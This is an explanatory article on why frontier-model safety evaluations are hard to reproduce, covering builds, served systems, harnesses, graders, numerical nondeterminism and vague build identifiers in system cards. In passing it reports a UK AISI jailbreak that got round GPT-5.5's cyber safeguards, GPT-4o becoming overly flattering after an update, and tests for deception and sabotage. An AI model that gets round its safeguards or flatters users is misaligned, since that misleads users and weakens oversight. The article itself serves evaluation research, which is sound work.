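# Reproducing frontier model evaluations when the tested build may not be the running build

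## What must stay fixed for a safety test to be repeated?

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model behaves when a request or situation could lead to harm, such as whether it explains how to build a weapon or deletes files that a user told it to leave alone. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Government institutes, universities and other companies also run their own evaluations. Regulators, customers and other researchers rely on the numbers, which usually appear under a product name such as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. Each name refers to a system with many parts, which developers change often.

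In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer reports that its model helps with 5% of a set of harmful requests. Two months later, an outside group sends the same requests to the model of the same name and measures 9%. The developer may have got its number wrong, the outside group may have tested differently, the model may have changed in between, or the gap may be due to chance. The two percentages and the model's name are not enough to tell which.

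### The parts behind a score

The model itself is a build, one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces. If the developer trained the model further after testing it, the outsiders measured a different build, which may refuse fewer requests.

On a hosted service, users reach the build only through a served system, which consists of the running build (the one that answers requests), the system prompt (the provider's instructions placed before a conversation), input and output filters, routing between machines or models, and the inference software and hardware. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that providers document few of these layers, so an outsider cannot tell how much of an observed behaviour comes from the weights. If the developer tested with an output filter and outsiders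 tested through a channel without one, the measured rate of a behaviour could go from 5% to 9% with no change to the weights.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, limits its time and attempts, and collects its output. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, under one harness and 55.4% under another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Safety scores can also change with the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. A scaffold is the part of a harness that adds reasoning steps or splits up the work. Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the pooled score. The third split each question into separate calls to the model, usually lost the multiple-choice options, and lowered measured safety by 7.3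 percentage points. On questions that test for flattery of the user, this scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so an outsider with a different harness cannot correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a constant.

Environment state is everything outside the model that a run can touch or depend on at a given moment, such as files, packages, network access and websites. It matters much more for an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, than for a model answering a plain question. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of left-pad, a small package whose removal from the npm registry in 2016 broke thousands of programs that depended on it. An agent whose task required left-pad could have passed a test one day and failed it the next. Similarly,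 if a safety test asks a model to fetch something dangerous from a website, an attempt that was harmless because the site was down would count as a failure if the site were up when the test was repeated.

Sampling makes test results vary by chance. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one run and help on the next. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses "sampling stability" for how little a model's choices vary over such repeats, and "perturbation stability" for how little they vary when the tester changes irrelevant details of the prompt. How far sampling could explain the example depends on the number of requests. If the true failure rate was 7% both times and every answer was an independent draw, about a third of all pairs of tests with 100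 requests each would differ by four percentage points or more. With 1,000 requests in each test, fewer than one pair in a thousand would differ by that much.

The grader decides which answers count as failures. It is strictly part of the environment state, but it is treated separately here because it can produce the whole gap between two results on its own. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used eight evaluators from published studies to score the same 520 answers, which Llama 3 gave to harmful requests under one automated attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one of the researchers, labelling by hand, found 5.0%. The evaluator with the highest figure flagged 34 answers that the human did not count, nearly all of them refusals. It scores the answer alone, so it can flag a refusal to explain bomb-making because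 the refusal mentions bombs. The cutoff also matters. When a judge model rated answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Many graders are language models, so the grader can also change between tests. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. Replacing an older judge with a newer one can therefore more than halve the measured failure rate, even when the tested model stays the same.

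### Exact repeats, reproduction and replication

Scientists distinguish several ways of repeating a study but don't always use the same terms for them. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each gather their own data on the same question. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) says that a different team reproduces a result if it uses the original set-up and replicates it if it uses a different one. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, so older computing papers may do the same.

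Repeating a model test exactly means getting the same outputs word for word, which hosted models do not offer. Some providers let users reduce the randomness, but Michaelov and colleagues found none that offers fully deterministic generation. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) add in *Silent Updates* that such a control works only within one build and does not keep that build in service. A later party can exactly repeat only the analysis of saved outputs. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats every new set of answers as a statistical replication.

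Here, reproducing a result means running the same tasks on the same build and served system, with the same harness, environment state and grader, and getting a score that agrees with the original within a stated tolerance. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* also calls for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, not identical figures. Replicating a finding means testing the same conclusion with new materials, such as other requests, another harness or another grader.

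Safety claims differ in which of these they need. An authentic transcript is enough to show that a system once gave dangerous help, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for such existence proofs. A rate such as 5% needs reproduction. Readers usually want to conclude from the rate that the model seldom helps with harmful requests, and that conclusion needs replication too, since the figure may depend on one list of requests and one grader. Hardly any safety claim needs an exact repeat, because users draw fresh samples anyway. But the rate and the broader conclusion are both about a particular build and served system, so those must stay fixed. If an outsider unknowingly tests a different build, the results describe a different model, whereas changing the harness shows how robust the original finding is.

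In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, a single-author preprint, Joshi (2026) shows that these exercises can give different results for the same finding. The test is a chess variant in which the opponent can secretly move royal status from piece to piece, and the model must estimate the probability that each piece holds it. Joshi takes the squared error of the model's estimates and subtracts that of a guesser who gives every piece equal odds, so a positive score means the model did worse than guessing. An earlier study had found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the guesser. It did so again on new games with the original set-up, by 0.053. Joshi then ran the old set-up and a rebuilt one back to back, on the same day and under the same model name, and the model's deficit was 0.043 smaller with the rebuilt one (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.067). Six components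 of the set-up had changed together, so Joshi cannot tell which of them mattered. Under the rebuilt set-up, Gemini 3.1 still did worse than the guesser and Gemini 3.7 did better, but the two models differ in product tier as well as release.

In practice, many attempts fail before such details matter. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Thirteen were too incomplete to run. Of the other five, the team fully reproduced none, and two seemed partially reproducible. Most of these failures were due to missing files rather than changed models. The team also notes that repeating a study on a commercial model fits neither of ACM's definitions, because outside researchers intend to use the original set-up but the model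 in it may have changed.

### What a name refers to

Older branches of computer security have largely solved the problem of identifying which software a finding applies to. A public notice of a software flaw lists the affected versions, and a firmware audit cites a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Ristea and Mavroudis use three definitions to explain what these identifiers provide that a model name lacks.

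Let I be a set of identifiers and S the set of system configurations that matter for some class of claims. A resolution is a rule that leads from an identifier to the configuration it stands for, or to nothing, which the symbol ⊥ marks:

r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

Whether an identifier keeps its meaning depends on where and when people use it. A context C is therefore a collection of possible observations, for instance all requests in a given year, from a given country or by a given group of users. Referential stability, written stable(r, i, C), holds when the identifier i leads to the same result throughout:

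there is one s in S ∪ {⊥} such that r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A claim φ about the system named i, meant for use in context C, is bound when

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

and otherwise it is unbound. In words, a bound claim carries an identifier from which a later party can recover the configuration that somebody tested. The second condition covers retired models. A name that always leads to nothing is perfectly stable, and useless to anyone who wants to check a result. Being bound does not make a claim true, either. A badly run test of a precisely identified system yields a bound claim that is wrong.

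A file hash is a stable identifier because any change to the file produces, for practical purposes, a different hash. It refers to the same contents no matter who looks it up or when, though somebody still has to keep a copy of the file. Git, the system most programmers use to store successive versions of their code, has identifiers that vary in stability. It names each saved version, or commit, by a hash, which is stable. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit, so "the main branch passes the safety test" may be a bound claim only until someone adds a commit. Tags label fixed points such as releases and stay put by convention, but their owner can move or delete them.

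Hosted model names are more like the labels than the hash. An alias, which the provider may point to a newer build, works like a branch. A dated identifier such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 works like a tag. The provider presents it as fixed to one build, and users have to trust that it is. Even if the weights stay the same, the filters, system prompts and serving software around them can change under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis saw dozens of different backend fingerprints behind single dated names within two months. Users of a downloaded open-weight model can hash the weights and keep them, though Michaelov and colleagues advise recording the software and hardware too, since both can alter behaviour.

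Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes continuity of the artefact, where the tested file is the deployed file, from continuity of behaviour, which also requires the same model version, instructions, tools, retrieval settings and environment. If the code is identical but the model behind it has changed, only continuity of the artefact holds. Azarang surveyed 47 platforms that software teams use to deliver code, models or agents, and found none whose default records include a single content-based identifier, such as a hash, covering all of these components.

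Whoever defines such an identifier would also have to decide what to leave out. If S includes every server and software patch, almost no hosted name is stable for a week, and developers can fairly object that replacing a faulty machine does not cancel a safety result. But if S includes only weights, removing a filter does not count as a change. The definitions leave this open, since S includes whatever configurations are "relevant" to the claim. Azarang proposes listing in advance which components must match and which may differ, and that seems the workable approach. For a refusal rate, the components that must match would surely include the filters and the system prompt.

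### What a failed replication shows

Ristea and Mavroudis use their definitions mainly to interpret disagreements between groups. Suppose one group reports a refusal rate for a named model and a second group gets a different one. If the name refers to the same build throughout, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, then either the original claim was wrong or the two groups measured differently. The second group can rerun the test with the first group's harness and grader. If the gap persists under identical conditions, the original claim is in doubt.

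If the same model name can refer to different builds, a replication may fail because the system changed. A second group can match every request, setting and scoring rule and still not know whether it has refuted the original claim or tested a different system. The claim may well have been true of the configuration the first group tested. A successful replication is also weaker evidence, because matching scores do not show that both groups tested the same system.

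A provider can change a model without renaming it and without acting in bad faith. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that gave too much weight to short-term approval from users, and the model became markedly more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the generic name stayed the same throughout. A researcher who measured flattery during those days and a colleague who repeated the test a week later could have got different results and both been right. Providers also change filters and routing for maintenance, to manage load, or to make the service safer, and few users would want them to stop. The National Academies note that a failed replication can be useful when it uncovers an unknown source of variation, but someone has to be able to trace that source.

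The outside group that got 9% can check some possible causes of the gap itself. Regrading the developer's saved answers, if the developer will share them, shows whether the grader contributes to it. Running the developer's harness in a restored copy of the original environment removes differences in method, and repeating the run several times shows how much the score varies by chance. If the two results still differ by four points, the remaining possible causes are the served system and the build, which none of these steps can test. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models and found none that publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one in the safety documents. Without attestation (a signed statement from protected hardware about the software and weights it is running), the group has to rely on the developer's record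 of the build it tested.

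## Which build do published safety reports describe?

Developers rarely publish a full record of the build they tested. Most system cards identify the model by a family name, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. When developers say more about the tested build, they tend to use terms like "near-final" or "representative", which outsiders cannot check. A single card may also combine results from the released build, a checkpoint (a build saved during training, possibly before the final one), and a helpful-only build, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

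### The o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 with a system card on 5 December 2024. In the card, o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview, on a number of tests. The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked why, and guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. He said it had run the preparedness evaluations, which test for capabilities that could cause severe harm, on an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well". Asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, Roon said that progress was so fast that staff had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness evaluations were meant more to certify that a model is not dangerous than to measure exactly what it can do.

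Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), collected these exchanges and found the explanation unacceptable. OpenAI had published the o1 system card alongside the model to show whether o1 was safe to release, but had run many of the tests on a weaker model. OpenAI conceded in the card that its preparedness evaluations give only a lower bound on the risks. Mowshowitz answered that ruling out danger requires an upper bound, and that testing a weaker checkpoint widens the gap between the two. On 11 December he asked OpenAI which results described the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer.

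The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's o1 system card lists two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations, the multilingual tests, and the tests of the model's written reasoning on the December release. The preparedness evaluations and external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave, used the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI says the later releases were better at following formats and instructions. It calls these changes "incremental post-training improvements" to an unchanged base model, and for that reason decided that the earlier results still applied.

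OpenAI may have added this list after publication. Mowshowitz went through the card section by section within about a week of its release, and complained that OpenAI had not even found time to add a note saying the card was out of date. Roon, too, was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better". Both remarks would be odd if the list had been in the original version. They aren't conclusive, since a reader can overlook a short passage and *Scope of testing* is undated.

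If the list is right, even a careful reader like Mowshowitz could not tell from the scores which build had produced them, and he guessed wrong in both directions. He concluded that OpenAI had not used the released o1 for its tests of disallowed content, but OpenAI says it ran its safety evaluations on the December release. He also assumed from the strong results that METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out tasks on their own, had tested the final o1. METR's results appear in the card's section on external red teaming, which used the near-final checkpoint.

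OpenAI's reason for carrying the results over also fits poorly with Roon's explanation. If weak instruction-following lowered the checkpoint's preparedness scores, which OpenAI carried over, better instruction-following could have raised them. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly, and better instruction-following might well remove such failures. An "incremental" change could therefore still have been large enough to affect these tests, though none of this shows that o1 was dangerous.

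### How developers now describe the tested build

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes what each outside group received. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested "two pre-release checkpoints" from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the card. OpenAI says these "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio plans to repeat its tests on the deployed one. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each had access to "a representative launch checkpoint" and another with reduced refusals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, evaluated "a representative checkpoint of the final model".

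The statement about SecureBio is the clearest of these because it explicitly states that the tested and running builds differ. "Representative" could mean the released weights or something close to them, and OpenAI does not explain how close the match is or how it judged that.

UK AISI could not have run one of its tests with the released weights alone. The institute found a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied and took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside testers. The only independent result for the institute's own jailbreak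 describes an earlier served system.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested "a near-final, representative version" for three days and that SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only build and two configurations with safeguards.

Developers have a practical reason to give outsiders early builds. Outside tests take days or weeks, and a developer may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. If outsiders could test only the final build, the developer would have to delay the release or go ahead without their results. Early tests can also lead to repairs, as UK AISI's jailbreak did. These reasons for testing early checkpoints don't justify describing them vaguely. OpenAI named the two o1 checkpoints and listed which tests had used each, and it could do the same for later models.

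Anthropic is more specific. Abraham and Bucknall report that its card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes evaluations run on the final released build. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has also documented its model names as fixed identifiers, although the names no longer contain a date. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures for Opus 4.7 are the highest scores among several internal builds, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate the most a model could do, but that score may come from a build that customers don't use.

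Google, Meta and xAI refer to their models by family names, and OpenAI did much the same for GPT-5. Its GPT-5 card has results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers using the API can request gpt-5-2025-08-07. That date is GPT-5's release date, so readers may guess that this is the tested build. OpenAI does not confirm this in the card, and the o1 case shows how such guesses can be wrong.

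In the o1 case the mismatch made the released model look worse than it was, but a mismatch can also make a model look better. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had raised Llama 4's benchmark scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

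| Model | Tests | How the developer identifies the tested build | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Developer's safety, reasoning and multilingual tests | "o1-dec5-release" | *Scope of testing* |
| o1 | External red teaming, preparedness evaluations | "o1-near-final-checkpoint" | *Scope of testing* |
| GPT-5 | Developer's safety tests | gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, without a date | Abraham and Bucknall |
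| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | "two pre-release checkpoints" | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI and UK AISI | "a representative launch checkpoint", plus one with reduced refusals | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | "a representative checkpoint of the final model" | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Developer's tests of AI self-improvement | "final checkpoints" | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | "a near-final, representative version" | OpenAI |
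| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, two safeguarded configurations | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developer's tests | Final released build; for some dangerous capabilities, the highest score among several builds | Abraham and Bucknall |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Developer's tests | Family name | Abraham and Bucknall |
| Llama and Grok models | Developer's tests | Family name | Abraham and Bucknall |

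### Several builds and configurations in one card

Developers can have good reasons to test a build that customers will never use. If a model refuses to answer questions about dangerous biology, the refusals lower its score, which may then understate its capabilities. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about the practical obstacles to making biological weapons, below the threshold of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

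A helpful-only build avoids some of this guesswork, and OpenAI used one for the biological tests tied to its most severe risk level. Its results were close to the ordinary build's. One test was to predict how mutations affect the function of a human protein. The helpful-only build scored 0.35 and the ordinary build 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. Another was to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. The helpful-only build scored 0.45 and the ordinary build 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Neither build came near either threshold, so OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion with either.

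Anyone reproducing SecureBio's results would still need to know which build produced each figure. Astra's pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on a virology test. On a test of rebuilding published biological AI models, the helpful-only build reached 83% of the published performance.

Many figures in the cards also describe the build without the safeguards used in the served system. OpenAI tests Astra for disallowed content without them, to make sure the model's own behaviour is good enough. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would contain output flagged as possible harassment. OpenAI expects the actual rate to be lower because of its other safeguards, so outside tests of the public service may find fewer failures.

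For older models in a card's comparison tables, OpenAI takes the values from the latest versions of those models and warns that they may differ from the values it published at launch. The figures for GPT-5.4 in the GPT-5.5 card may therefore describe a later build than those in GPT-5.4's own card. OpenAI adds in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets also change, and advises against comparing scores directly across cards.

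### The Silent Updates Scorecard

To find out how common these gaps are, Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documents of nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups, on topics such as version names, changelogs and whether a safety evaluation can be traced to a deployed version. They also scored seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock, on four separate questions.

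They fixed the scoring rules in advance. One rater then answered the questions using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and recorded a source, a date and a verbatim passage for each score. The evidence fills more than 270 rows. Where documents had changed or were incomplete, the authors consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported the scores. If all nine companies scored zero on a question, the authors searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

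The nine companies averaged 16.4 of 37 possible points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Seven publish numerical safety metrics, six compare the safety of successive versions, and six document substantial re-evaluation at major releases. All nine offer versioned or dated model names, but only Anthropic says that the build it evaluated is a fixed build customers can call. Abraham and Bucknall count this as partial, because outsiders still cannot trace a model's response to the evaluation of the build that produced it, at Anthropic or at any of the other eight companies.

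The paper calls this missing link a chain of custody and tried to establish one for each company. It checked whether the company's most recent public safety evaluation named a unique build, whether customers could still access that build, and whether the method was detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. It found no complete chain. Seven of the companies run a chatbot as well as selling direct access to their models, and none of the seven discloses which dated build the chatbot uses. Even if a developer named the tested build precisely, chatbot users would not know whether they were talking to it.

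Only one rater applied the scorecard, so nobody can tell how often a second would have disagreed. The co-author audited the evidence but did not rescore it. The paper gives two counts, "four of nine" and 3/9, in the same sentence on whether changelogs describe changes in behaviour as well as new releases. Meta's total is hard to interpret because its hosted service was partly closed to new users during the study. The scorecard covers only what companies make public, so a zero does not mean that a company keeps no internal record.

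The zero for tracing a response to an evaluation also depends on how strictly one reads the question. As listed, the question is whether public information allows someone to map the deployed model to a published evaluation. Opus 4.7 arguably passes that test, since it has a fixed name and Anthropic states that it evaluated the released build. But Abraham and Bucknall's analysis requires a way to verify that the running weights, system prompt and filters match what the company tested. Anthropic fails that stricter test, as do the other eight companies, because customers have only the company's word for which build is running. The zero is therefore best read as a lack of proof, since Anthropic is ahead of the other eight on disclosure.

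### Variants without their own card

Developers often sell a more powerful variant of a model without publishing a separate card for it. Mowshowitz complained in 2024 that the o1 card did not cover o1 pro, though OpenAI had released the two together. Developers usually defend this by saying that the variant has the same weights as the model in the card. OpenAI makes this argument for GPT-5.5 Pro, which it describes as "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. It generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

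If the weights are the same, the build is the same, and many safety results may well carry over. But the served system is different, and OpenAI's own figures show that the difference can matter. On questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% expert baseline once OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. Pro answered 49 of the 60 questions correctly, one more than it needed to match the baseline. Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 percentage points higher on a test of general biochemistry, and Pro scored 8.29 points higher.

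These differences did not change OpenAI's conclusions. It had set a 30% jump on the biochemistry test as its threshold for further investigation, and it already applied its safeguards for high biological risk to GPT-5.5. Repeating every test on every variant would be expensive and, on some tests, would add little. OpenAI left Pro out of one set of hacking challenges because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. Testing a variant only where the setting might matter seems reasonable, provided that OpenAI states which tests it skipped so readers know which results for Pro are assumed.

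For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI has added two appendices to Astra's card since publishing it. The first, added on 22 September 2026, covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The second, added on 29 September, covers dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Reports that change after publication

Anyone reproducing a result also has to know which version of the report it comes from. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini compared archived copies and found that some figures had changed again by the next day.

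| Test and model | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Around 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Internal version of ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics), GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
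| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that it had withdrawn the post for a reason that it could not disclose but that was unrelated to the figures. It said it had corrected the numbers so that they would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. It also said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". This implies that figures for one model may come from more than one checkpoint, which readers of the post could not have checked.

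Ordinary variation could account for the change in Astra's hallucination rate, which halved the published figure but was only 2.2 points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI does not give the number of test items in the system card, so outsiders cannot calculate how much variation to expect. The drop of nearly ten points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is harder to explain this way, because it is larger and because OpenAI usually takes its rivals' scores from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself.

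Some of the changes favoured models other than Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. The change to the hacking test more than doubled the score of Astra's predecessor, Sol. OpenAI later considered restoring Sol's original score, because the higher one it had published came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

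System cards change too, but OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes at the top of Astra's card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The same day, it noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix. Readers can therefore find two results for Astra on what looks like the same test. According to Abraham and Bucknall, xAI used the Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

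A log like this lets readers cite a result with the date of the version they used. It is less useful for judging how much a correction mattered, because the HealthBench entry does not include the old values. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are normal because developers are still settling the checkpoint, configuration and harness in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a score to report what changed in how they measured it.

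## How much do results vary between identical runs?

OpenAI said its figures for Astra could differ by a few points partly because of the "evaluation run". An outsider whose score differs from the developer's therefore needs to know how much the score varies between runs when the build, served system, harness, environment and grader all stay the same. The difference is a reason to suspect a changed build only if it is larger than that variation.

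### Sampling and temperature

The probabilities from which the software draws each token (a word or word fragment) come from scores. If the model gives a possible next token i the score z_i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that many services let users choose. A lower temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, so the choice involves no chance. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers in practice.

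### From rounding to a different answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1230 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

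A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order of these additions changes. A server handles requests from several users together, in a batch. Each core can work through whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces and combines them at the end. The order of additions therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is. The server would produce the same output each time if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send.

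The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. On one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run of the same question, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The model always took the most probable token, so it wrote a different word on each run, and the rest of its output followed from that word.

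Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference would not affect a grade, and the experiment did not measure how often differences between answers would.

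Thinking Machines' fix is batch-invariant computation, which means adding the numbers in the same order at every batch size. Ordinary software might divide a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250 one time and into fewer, larger pieces another time. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256 and a remainder. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise the code, so the slowdown could shrink. People who run open-weight models themselves can accept the slower speed to get repeatable tests, but users of a hosted model depend on the provider to do so.

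### Numerical precision and benchmark accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences change scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, the common choice for running models, stores 7 binary digits of precision, FP16 stores 10, and FP32 stores 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

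| Test and number format | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-based (7B) | DeepSeek-R1, Llama-based (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

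The 9.15-point variation on AIME'24 is large partly because the test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. The two DeepSeek models also reason at length before answering, which gives small differences more chances to grow. In BF16, more than 90% of the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's answers on MATH500 diverged at some point when the set-up changed, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

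FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and calculating in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as stable. They did not test models above 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

They also write that the order of additions depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines quotes that passage and disputes it, because repeating the same calculation on the same GPU gives identical results. This dispute doesn't affect the measurements, because changing the batch size or the hardware can change the order of additions without any random scheduling.

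### What a seed fixes

At temperatures above 0, the software picks tokens with a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, but it leads to the same tokens only if the model's probabilities are also the same. Suppose the next random number is 0.48 and the software writes "know" whenever the number is below that word's probability. With the two sets of probabilities above, the same seed would produce "know" when its probability is 49.75% and some other word when it is 46.64%.

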